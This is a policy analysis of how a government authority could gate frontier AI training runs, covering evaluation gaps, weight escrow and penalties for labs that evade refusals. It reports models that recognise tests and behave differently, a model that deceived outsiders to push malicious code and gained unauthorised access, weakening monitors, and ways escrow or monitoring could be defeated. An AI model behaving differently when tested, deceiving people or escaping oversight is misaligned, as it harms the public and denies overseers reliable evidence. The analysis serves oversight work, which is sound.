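Earlier risk assessments relied heavily on the models' limited capabilities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic wrote as practice and was its first report of this kind, put the risk at very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that conclusion, also relying on the models' limited capabilities. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low".

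This is a serious problem for an authority that must approve training runs, because a lab applying to train a more capable model cannot rely on the limits of its current one. If METR is right that the case for safety now rests mostly on those limits, a lab that asked today to go well beyond them would have little else to support its application.

The November reviews were about using AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

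In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been literally true, but an official who read only that version would have thought the speed-up was much further below two.

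In a separate assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The index gave a lower multiple, 1.4, when it included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

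Anthropic's redactions covered most of METR's best evidence, but METR had the right to say so and to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A gating authority could see all the redacted material, but that would not settle whether to approve. METR says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain.

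### A model that recognises its test

The most damaging gap in the evidence is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. A dangerous model can then look safe, and running more of the same tests does not help. In its March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) called this its main disagreement with the company, because a model's awareness of being tested could weaken the evidence about its alignment.

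The problem has since become hard to avoid. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also warns that several properties that let one AI system monitor another are weakening. Such monitors usually read an agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them.

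The 96% figure does not show that the model was hiding anything. A model might raise the possibility of a test and then behave exactly as it would have otherwise. It might also suspect a test during real work and behave well there. The authority needs to know how much the model's behavior changes when it does not suspect a test, and a share of 96% leaves few such cases to examine.

Bad behavior in a test remains informative. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into real software by deceiving people who were not involved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the incident. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked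 in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behavior is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in this kind of test, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of the test. An authority would have to choose between those explanations before it could approve a successor.

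Volkswagen's diesel cars are a useful precedent. The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015 describes software that detected an official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls in full during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It did not admit using the software until regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

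The authority can copy both steps by observing the model doing real work and withholding the next permission until the lab explains any difference from the test results. But a model can learn during training to behave differently when tested, without anyone at the lab intending it and with no line of code that would reveal it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately and investigators could read it. Letting a powerful model misbehave inside a lab is also much more dangerous than letting a car misbehave on the road.

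One remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, in which a team actively searches for bad behavior. The authority could take real tasks from the lab's logs, change a few details to create an opportunity for misconduct, and mix them with unchanged tasks. Researchers can also suppress the model's internal signals associated with being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests, according to its system card (2025). Neither method can convincingly reproduce the rare situations that matter most, such as a real chance for the model to copy its own weights outside the lab.

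### The other gaps, in order of damage

The next most damaging gap in the authority's knowledge is what the new model will be able to do. Even the lab does not know, and Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its risk argument. The authority should make the lab commit to a forecast before day 60 and score it at each checkpoint. If the lab predicted that its model would complete 20% to 30% of a set of hacking tasks at 10^26 FLOP and it completed 45%, the authority should give little weight to the lab's forecast for 10^27. A good forecast at the first checkpoint would be reassuring, but capabilities could still change unexpectedly during the remaining nine-tenths of pretraining.

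The authority should next consider how far the lab pushed its existing models in testing. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it did not try. In June 2026, METR tried and failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself. The authority should have an independent team try to draw out each model's full abilities, with the lab's best tools and permission to fine-tune the model. It could also adopt the "assurance checklist" in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), a set of questions for the lab about whether its results might be misleading. OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in its tests of GPT-5, but a checklist depends on honest answers. The authority should also add a margin to every result, because even thorough testing can't rule out a better method appearing six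 months later.

Evidence that the lab leaves out ranks fourth, because inspectors with full access can recover much of it. The applicant should list every relevant test it ran, including abandoned and unfavourable ones, and give the authority the private version of anything it publishes. A lab may also leave out evidence because it has not found it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff discovered while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Staff discovered this honest mistake because of METR's request, which is a good reason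 to make labs hand over raw records as well as summaries.

Cotra would go further and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other labs could then try the same safety methods, outside scientists could contribute, and the public could judge how good the evaluators were. That public scrutiny would also discipline a government panel. But publication would sometimes help rivals build stronger models, so the authority should publish its reasoning and a list of what it withheld, and let a second cleared panel read the withheld evidence.

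Internal use ranks fifth for the decision to train, though it becomes more important on day 183. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) that labs have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found gaps in how OpenAI watched its internal agents in July. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argues for replacing reviews of each public release with periodic risk assessments of the whole company, which would cover unreleased models. The authority should also have people try to defeat the monitoring. Even with both measures, it would still depend on monitors that AISI expects to become less reliable.

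Unpublished training methods are the least harmful gap in the authority's knowledge, because tests of a checkpoint measure a method's effects even if the testers have never heard of it. The exception is a method that makes the tests less reliable. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, highlights a disclosure that Anthropic's training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write whatever scores well, which makes the text less useful for monitoring. The applicant should therefore give the authority a confidential list of every change in its training methods since its last approved model. The list would help evaluators decide where to look, but even the lab may not know which change produced a particular behavior.

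### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that 10% of proposed runs would produce a dangerous model, and that the authority's tests catch 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed:

P(dangerous | pass) = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

Here d is the share of runs that are dangerous, c is the share of dangerous models the tests catch, and f is the share of safe models they wrongly flag. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 applications, of which 100 are dangerous.

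| | Tests catch 70% | Tests catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 30 | 70 |
| Safe models that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 44% | 25% |

If a model passes the better tests, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 3.6%. After a pass on the weaker tests, the probability is still about 8%, so the authority has learned very little. If 57% of dangerous models recognised the tests and behaved well during them, a 70% catch rate would fall to 30%. The authority might not notice, because it would only see more models pass.

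The catch rate is the easiest of these numbers to estimate. The authority could have a separate team train models with hidden dangerous habits and count how many its evaluators catch. If they caught 14 out of 20, the best estimate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Across that interval, the chance of danger after a pass would range from 1.5% to 6.3%. Models made dangerous on purpose may also be easier to catch than ones that become dangerous by accident. The 10% starting figure is even less certain, because there have been too few frontier runs to estimate a failure rate.

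If a second test is as good as the first and its errors are independent, a model that passes both has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, down from 3.6% after one test. But the chance may stay close to 3.6% if a dangerous model that recognizes the first test also recognizes the second. The authority should therefore choose tests that would miss a dangerous model for different reasons, such as an adversarial audit and a review of the model's behavior in ordinary use.

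### How much danger justifies a refusal

The acceptable level depends on what the authority stands to gain and lose. If a safe model brings benefits worth B and a dangerous one brings an expected harm of H, approval is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is below

B / (B + H)

Suppose the applicant's model would bring $10 billion in benefits if safe, but if dangerous would have a one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, such as an engineered pandemic. The expected harm from a dangerous model is then $500 billion, so the limit on the probability that the model is dangerous is about 2%. The authority should refuse a model that has passed only one test, because the probability is still 3.6%, but could approve one that has passed two independent tests, which lower it to 1.2%.

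These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If only one dangerous model in 200 led to the catastrophe, the limit would rise to about 17%, and the authority could approve the model on the weaker tests. Critics and supporters of a gate often disagree more about this limit than about the quality of the tests. Setting it involves a judgement about how much risk to impose on the public, so the legislature should set the acceptable level of risk, and the authority should estimate whether a run falls below it.

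A temporary refusal needs less justification than a permanent one. With the figures above, the applicant's model has passed one test, but the authority would still have to refuse it. A second independent test has about an 88% chance of clearing the model, and the option to run it would be worth about $3.3 billion on average. A month's delay for the test would cost at most about $450 million in idle chip time, and less if the chips served customers in the meantime, so the authority should order the test.

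So on day 79 the authority would probably postpone its final decision. It would keep the run stopped, tell the lab which claim in its safety case was still too weak, and set a date for the next decision. The lab could appeal. If the second test turned out to share the first one's weakness, or if the model recognised both tests, the authority should refuse the rest of the run until the lab offered a different kind of evidence.

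## Holding the model weights in escrow

After a refusal on day 79, only the terms of the applicant's licence would stop it from using the checkpoint it already has. Escrow, in which a third party holds an asset until the parties meet agreed conditions, could make the refusal harder to ignore.

Model weights can be held in escrow in two ways. In deposit escrow, a third party keeps a copy of the weights, or a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that inspectors can later test the exact model the lab trained. The lab can still use its own copy. In control escrow, the chips encrypt the weights and several organisations each hold part of the key, so the lab cannot load its own model until enough of them agree. Deposit escrow is an ordinary commercial service, while control escrow for frontier models is still a proposal.

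### Depositing a copy or a fingerprint

A company that depends on a supplier's software may ask the supplier to deposit the source code with an agent, who hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells this service, now covers AI model weights too. Under the standard agreements that the law firm Pinsent Masons describes, the supplier has 30 days to make the deposit, and the agent then tests it. A gating authority should test deposits too, because one that nobody has tried to load may be incomplete. But 30 days is too long when the applicant reaches its first checkpoint nine days after launch. Software escrow also differs in purpose, because it protects the customer from losing the program but doesn't stop the supplier from using it.

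The smallest deposit is a hash, a digital fingerprint of the weights like those the lab already sends during training. A common type is 32 bytes long, while the applicant's full checkpoint takes about 24 terabytes, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The hash should also cover the optimizer state because, as *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a study of removing data from trained models, points out, identical weights will develop differently in further training without it.

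The authority cannot test a model using only its fingerprint, so it still needs the lab to produce the weights. It also cannot use the fingerprint to search for hidden copies, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint but leaves the model practically the same. A deposited copy would let the authority test the day 69 model even if the lab later lost or withheld it, and test it again when better methods appeared.

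Evaluators can test a model without seeing its weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes AISI's pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Anthropic supplied a model and AISI supplied test questions about biology. OpenMined ran both inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, so that neither side could see the other's material. Once everything was loaded, the evaluation took less than two hours. Scher and Thiergart propose using similar hardware to confirm that the model under test is the one the lab trained or deployed. This would catch a lab that submitted a weaker model.

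### Splitting the key

Encrypting the weights is easy, but someone has to hold the key. If the authority held it alone, one thief or corrupt official could decrypt the weights. Threshold secret sharing avoids this by dividing the key among N holders so that any t of them can rebuild it, but fewer than t learn nothing about it.

For a 3-of-5 scheme, software chooses a random curve:

f(x) = s + ax + bx² (mod p)

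Here s is the key, a and b are random numbers, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by a prime number p. The five holders receive f(1) to f(5). Any three points determine the curve, so three holders together can calculate f(0), which is s. Two points are consistent with every possible value of s, so two holders know no more about the key than an outsider.

Suppose p = 17, s = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The shares are then 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11, and the first three holders can recover the key:

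s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 45 − 48 + 10 = 7

A real key would have about 10^77 possible values instead of 17. In this simple scheme, the computer that rebuilds the key briefly holds all of it. In *HE-OFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models on encrypted data, the holders create the key jointly and each contribute to the decryption, so no party ever has the whole key.

The five holders for the applicant's model might be the gating authority, a federal court, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, a US standards agency), AISI and the lab itself. Opening the model would require three holders to agree, so the lab would need two others. The authority and NIST could not open it by themselves, which matters if both answer to the president. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on identity escrow in China, warns that when a state appoints the key holders, their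 independence depends on institutions rather than mathematics. The scheme cannot ensure that any holder would be willing to refuse the government.

In an ordinary 3-of-5 scheme, four of the ten possible groups of three leave out the authority, so the other holders could overrule its refusal. To give the authority a veto, the software could make two pieces that are both necessary, give one to the authority, and split the other among the remaining four holders so that any two of them can rebuild it. But the model becomes unusable if the authority loses its piece. The table assumes that each holder independently has a 5% chance of being unable to supply its share.

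| Who must take part | Chance that nobody can open the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| All three of three holders | 14% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% |
| The authority and any two of the other four | 5% |

Even a society of cryptographers, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, had to void its 2025 election because one of three trustees had lost a key and the system needed all three (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). Turner reports that the association then adopted a 2-of-3 rule and clearer written procedures. A society can repeat an election, but if the key to the applicant's finished pretraining checkpoint were lost, the lab would lose about $1.4 billion worth of computing. The authority should therefore keep a sealed backup of its key share with a court other than the one that already holds a share.

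### Releasing the key to approved chips

The holders should send their shares to particular chips, not to the lab's staff. Attested computing, in which a chip proves what software it is running, makes this possible in principle:

1. The chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and records a hash of the software it has loaded.
2. It signs the record with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
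3. Each key holder checks the signature and confirms that the software is the approved version.
4. Holders who agree to the release encrypt their shares so that only the approved chip can read them.
5. The chip rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

Ansari explains that Nvidia's H100 already has a built-in key, a firmware check and signed reports. The idea that these features could be used to release shares of a weight key is inferred from standard cryptography, and nobody has demonstrated it for frontier training. Ansari rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as speculative and found no prototype. Designers would still have to decide how to manage the keys and what to do when a key holder does not respond.

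NVIDIA says the secure hardware in its Vera Rubin NVL72 protects a rack of 72 AI chips rather than a single chip, and VentureBeat calls it the first product to protect a whole rack. Even if each of those chips equalled ten H100s, the applicant would need more than 400 racks, and they would all have to exchange data securely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon is working on network cards that would encrypt traffic between servers.

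Few published proposals apply these methods to regulation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the closest to control escrow, which it calls "model locking". AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, and an oversight body would issue the decryption keys, perhaps only with several parties' consent. The lab could train and test its model freely but would need a key to release it or move it elsewhere, so model locking would restrict release more than training. The paper acknowledges that this would not prevent the lab from misusing the model internally.

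Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that could also control internal use. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls everything entering and leaving the chip. This processor would encrypt the weights before they left and could specify which other devices may decrypt them. Any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe its secret keys.

Researchers have built working locks for smaller models, but these locks are designed to protect a model's owner from its users. The prototypes in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) tie a model to authorised devices. *LoREnc* (2026), tested mainly on image generators, gives users an altered model that works properly only with keys from a secure environment. In control escrow, the lock has to stop the owner, who would have an unlocked copy unless the chips encrypted the weights from the start.

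### The applicant's checkpoints under control escrow

The table shows how control escrow would work under the licence timetable. It assumes secure hardware that does not yet exist at this scale. Each step requires the authority and two of the other four holders to release the key.

| Day | What the chips encrypt | What the key permits | If the holders refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Backup checkpoints saved during training | Training up to 10^26 FLOP | The run does not start |
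| 69 | The full checkpoint, with optimizer state | Tests on the evaluators' machines | Nobody can test the model, so the run stays stopped |
| 79 | The same checkpoint | The rest of pretraining | The checkpoint stays locked while the lab appeals |
| 115 | A snapshot, while training continues | Tests on the evaluators' machines | Training continues unless the authority orders a halt |
| 160 | The pretrained model | Post-training, which the holders approved on day 79 unless the authority has since halted the run | The model stays locked |
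| 183 | The finished weights | Monitored internal use for safety work | The model stays in an isolated test environment |
| 243 to 273 | The same weights | Use in developing a successor | Only safety work continues |

Some of the 320,000 chips will fail during the run, and the lab will have to reload a recent backup each time. The key holders could not meet for every restart, so the cluster would need a temporary key that the chips erase at the next planned stop, and until then the security of the weights would depend on the security of the chips.

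Escrow could not stop the run on day 115, because the weights would already be readable in the chips' memory. The authority would need another way to halt it, such as an on-chip licence or an order to the data centre's owner.

After a refusal on day 79, the holders should keep their shares, because a court might reverse the decision or the lab might produce better evidence. Once the refusal is final, the authority could destroy its share and all backups of it. This would make every encrypted copy of the checkpoint useless, though any unencrypted copy would still work.

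### Why escrow depends on the hardware

Training uses the weights at every step, so the chips must be able to read them. A lab with full control of the chips could copy the weights before they are encrypted. Escrow can therefore prevent the lab from resuming training or using the model later only if something also limits the lab's control of the hardware.

Chips that computed directly on encrypted weights would remove this weakness. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists that method as an unsolved problem, along with secure hardware and splitting the model among several parties. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues measured how much retraining someone with only part of a model would need to restore its performance. Game-playing agents were harder to restore than image-recognition models, and the difficulty depended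 more on which parameters were missing than on how many. They suggest that splitting might work where training is very expensive. But the applicant has the data and the chips. If recovery took a tenth of the original compute, the applicant could restore its day 69 checkpoint in less than a day.

Today's secure hardware is also vulnerable to someone who can open the machine. SecurityWeek reports that researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, and that the attack could also defeat the protections on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel (2025) considers such attacks outside the scope of its product's protections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), however, argues that current hardware can protect weights. That may be true against ordinary users, but a lab that owns its data centre has the time and skill for a physical attack.

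Petrie and colleagues are confident some version of their enclosure is feasible, though early versions may be less secure. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, so the applicant might not have to replace its hardware. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that people could still illegally obtain chips that lack the mechanism. An unencrypted copy of the weights would run on those chips.

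In the meantime, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one data centre with strong security and monitoring the site closely. At two bytes per parameter, the applicant's weights take up about 4 terabytes. If the site could send out only 10 megabytes a second, copying them over the network would take 4.6 days, although compression would shorten this and somebody could carry the weights out on a drive. Renting the cluster would help, because the lab would then need an accomplice at the cloud company to tamper with the machines.

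### Proving that a lab has deleted a model

Inspectors can watch the lab's staff wipe a drive, but they cannot prove that no other copy exists. *Unlearning at Scale* notes that removing training data from one store does not remove it from backups, caches or checkpoints. Cryptographic proofs cannot rule out other copies either. *ZK-APEX* (2025) lets a device prove that it has modified a model as instructed, but the device may still hold the old version.

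Barnett adds that even tamper-proof logs of the whole run might not be enough, because the developer could extract the weights from the chips' physical signals much more easily than an outsider could. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends hardware with anti-cloning guarantees to prevent covert copies. This might help with models trained on such hardware from the start, but it could not account for copies made earlier.

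A hidden copy of the applicant's weights would fit in the memory of about 50 H100s, far too few for a satellite to find, but finishing the refused run in secret on 10,000 H100s would take about seven years. Barnett would therefore monitor the developer's inference once a dangerous model exists, but warns that someone might have moved a copy elsewhere before the monitoring began.

### The Clipper chip

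The US government tried key escrow in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let investigators with legal authorisation decrypt them. Smid, who managed the programme, and Denning, an outside reviewer, describe its safeguards in *Key Escrowing Today*. NIST and the Treasury each held half of every chip's key, and investigators needed both halves. The officers who delivered the halves could not decrypt calls. Investigators had to confirm afterwards that they had destroyed the key. A weight escrow should use the same separation of duties.

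The scheme's technical flaw was in the chips. Each chip had to send a data field that would let investigators recover the key to the conversation, and the receiving chip would not decrypt anything without it. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls finding that only a 16-bit checksum protected this field. A user could find a fake field that passed the check after about 65,000 attempts. Denning and Smid estimated that this would take 42 minutes, which was too slow for a live call but fast enough for email. Investigators would then have been unable to read the messages, even if the agencies had guarded their halves perfectly. Weight escrow would fail in the same way if a lab copied the weights before the chips encrypted them.

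Clipper also failed commercially. Blaze says only AT&T built a full product around it, and the digital-rights group EFF says the proposal was dead by 1996 after massive public opposition. A weight escrow would be easier to impose, because it would apply to a few licensed companies instead of everyone who wanted a private conversation. But mistakes would do more harm, because a lab could not resume its run without the key to its checkpoint, while people could keep talking if the government lost a Clipper key.

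### Whether escrow is worth its costs

Escrow gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. The industry group M3AAWG summarises a report by security experts who warned that government access to encrypted communications would create "concentrated targets" for criminals. To reduce this risk, the organisation storing the weights should receive only an encrypted copy and no part of the key. The evaluators' machines would also need strong protection, since the weights would be readable there during tests.

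Delay is a smaller problem if the holders meet only at planned stops. Clipper's designers aimed to let investigators decrypt messages within two hours of a valid request. Leaving the applicant's training cluster idle for that long would cost about $1.3 million. The more serious problem is that escrow could give officials access to weights worth billions of dollars. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* concludes that a state should not use identity escrow if courts cannot restrain the body in charge, and the same caution applies to weights.

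Escrow between countries would be weaker still. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could make its promises on AI more credible by placing money, other assets or computing resources with a third party. It warns that a country with powerful AI might steal the deposit back, although the third party might be able to destroy it first. Destroying money would hurt the country that deposited it, but model weights are a poor guarantee of good behavior because a country that had kept another copy would lose little if the deposited one were destroyed.

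The authority should require deposit escrow from the applicant now, with a fingerprint of the weights at every planned stop and an encrypted copy of each checkpoint it has to judge. Control escrow is worth testing first on a rented cluster, where the lab does not own the machines. The authority should not rely on control escrow to enforce a refusal until independent attackers with physical access have tried and failed to extract the weights.

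## Making evasion and relocation unprofitable

Escrow, inspections and meters make a refusal harder to defy, but not impossible. On day 80 the applicant would still have 320,000 chips, perhaps a hidden copy of its checkpoint, and customers waiting for a better model. It would be more likely to obey if it didn't expect to profit from cheating.

### Why a lab might cheat

The simplest motive for evasion or relocation is revenue, because a lab that releases a better model first can take customers from its rivals. Investors add to the pressure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the industry as a race for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But investors do not always punish delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading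 after the company announced its 14-day wait and six-week pretraining delay. Investors might react differently if a rival had just released a better model.

A lab may also cheat because it expects others to. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call this a collective action problem. They cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would go ahead without him.

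The hardest motive to counter is a sincere belief that the lab's lead makes the world safer. Amodei supports a government power to block training, but also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. An executive who shared that fear and had less faith in the authority might decide that obeying a refusal was more dangerous than defying it. A fine would do little to deter someone who thought obeying would lead to catastrophe.

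### Four ways around a refusal

A lab can defy the authority openly by continuing the run and arguing in court that the authority's refusal was unlawful. The authority would easily detect this, but a 90-day run might finish before a judge ruled.

A lab that reports falsely appears to comply, for example by leaving a cluster out of its declarations or describing a training run as serving customers. In these cases, the authority's main difficulty is detecting the false report.

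Restructuring can be harder to punish than lying, because it may be legal. A lab might divide a project among subsidiaries so that no single company needs permission, or spread its hardware over clusters too small to need registration. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime even if the money was obtained legally. A gate should likewise make it an offence to divide a run or a cluster to avoid a threshold, and it should treat related companies as one developer.

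Finally, a lab can move the run to a country that has no gate. Unless the law covers what a US company does abroad, the authority could know about the move and still have no violation to punish.

### How large a fine would have to be

For a lab that cares only about money, evasion does not pay when

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the authority detects the violation and imposes the penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what the lab gains by cheating. Suppose the applicant earns $50 billion a year, and skipping the review would give it a 60-day lead that raises its revenue by 10% while it lasts. The gain is then

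$50 billion × 60/365 × 10% ≈ $0.82 billion

If the chance of detection is 30%, the penalty must exceed about $2.7 billion.

| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters | Share of the lab's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8.2 billion | 16% |
| 30% | $2.7 billion | 5.5% |
| 60% | $1.4 billion | 2.7% |
| 90% | $0.9 billion | 1.8% |

New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, and California's SB 53 also has a $1 million maximum. Both laws are mainly about disclosure, so their fines weren't designed to stop a training run. If a gate copied them, the applicant's gain would be about 800 times the fine, and even certain detection would not deter the applicant.

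The EU's fines come much closer to making evasion unprofitable. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For the applicant, 3% is $1.5 billion, which would be enough if the chance of detection were above about 55%. But the Act bases the limit on turnover from the previous financial year. If the applicant's revenue had doubled since then, the maximum fine would be $750 million, less than the applicant stood to gain.

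Penalties of the necessary size have a precedent. Volkswagen paid a US criminal penalty of $2.8 billion in 2017 over its diesel software. But the threat of large penalties had not stopped the company from cheating for years, probably because its managers thought detection was unlikely. Deterrence depends on a lab's own estimate of p, so the authority should publicise some of the violations it catches and how it caught them.

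The $0.82 billion could also be far too low. If the lead raised the market value of a $500 billion company by 2%, the owners would gain another $10 billion, and with a 30% chance of detection the fine would have to exceed $36 billion. A legislature is unlikely to approve a fine that large, and a young lab might be unable to pay it.

It may be easier to raise the chance of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for repeated audits. If an auditor checks m of a company's n controls each time and finds a fault in any one it checks with probability d, the chance of finding a particular fault within c audits is

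1 − (1 − dm/n)^c

With 8 of 20 controls checked and d at 80%, one audit has a 32% chance of finding the fault, and three have a 69% chance. The same arithmetic applies if the authority visits 8 of the applicant's 20 sites each time. With yearly visits, a 90-day run could end before the second visit. With monthly visits, the chance of detection would reach 69% by the end of the run, and the necessary fine would fall from about $2.6 billion to $1.2 billion. This assumes that each visit is an independent chance to find the run, but a disguise that fools the inspectors once may well fool them again.

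### When the inspector also has a choice

The chance of detection has been fixed so far, but inspections cost money, and an authority that expects everyone to comply will be tempted to skip them. An inspection game models this by letting the lab choose whether to comply and the authority choose whether to inspect. In the simple version below, an inspection costs the authority c and always catches a violation in time to prevent the harm H. Each cell gives the lab's payoff first and the authority's second.

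| | Authority inspects | Authority does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Lab complies | 0, −c | 0, 0 |
| Lab cheats | G − F, −c | G, −H |

If the authority always inspected, the lab would never cheat, so the authority would want to save money by inspecting less. But if it never inspected, the lab would always cheat, so the only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. The authority inspects with probability G/F, so that the lab gains nothing on average from cheating. The lab cheats with probability c/H, so that the authority gains nothing from changing how often it inspects.

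If a lab stood to gain $0.82 billion by cheating and the fine were $2.7 billion, the authority would inspect 30% of the time. If an inspection cost $5 million and an undetected violation did $500 million of harm, the lab would cheat 1% of the time. Doubling the fine would halve the inspection rate to 15%, but the lab would still cheat 1% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and notes that later researchers have debated whether it holds in games with many rounds or players.

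The paradox that makes bigger fines look less useful arises only if the authority cuts inspections whenever it can. If the law required the authority to inspect at least 35% of the time, the applicant would lose money on average by cheating, and a larger fine would deter it more. The minimum rate needs its own funding, because after inspections have deterred cheating for several years, somebody will propose cutting them.

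The officials' own incentives also affect how often the lab cheats. If they felt only a tenth of the harm from a missed violation, the lab in this game would cheat 10% of the time. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) models a regulator that pays to enforce the rules and receives a government reward for catching a developer that breaks them. Rewards could make inspectors more diligent, but could also lead them to exaggerate minor faults. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites research in which rewarding inspectors changed the violation rate in unexpected directions. A fixed inspection rate is safer than paying inspectors a bonus for each violation they find.

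### Remedies that act before the run ends

A lab pays a fine after the investigation and appeals, and by then it has its model. If the model is dangerous, collecting $2.7 billion does not make it safe. The authority therefore also needs remedies that stop the run or take away its benefits.

| Remedy | Who carries it out | How soon it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new chip deliveries | Chip makers and exporters | Over months | The lab keeps the chips it has |
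| Cut off cloud access | The cloud company | Within hours | Useless if the lab owns the cluster |
| Cut off power | The utility or the site's owner | Within hours | Some sites have their own generators |
| Ban use of the resulting model | The authority, with cloud companies | At once for a public service | The lab may still use the model internally |
| Prosecute executives | Prosecutors | After years, though the threat works sooner | Prosecutors must prove what each person knew |

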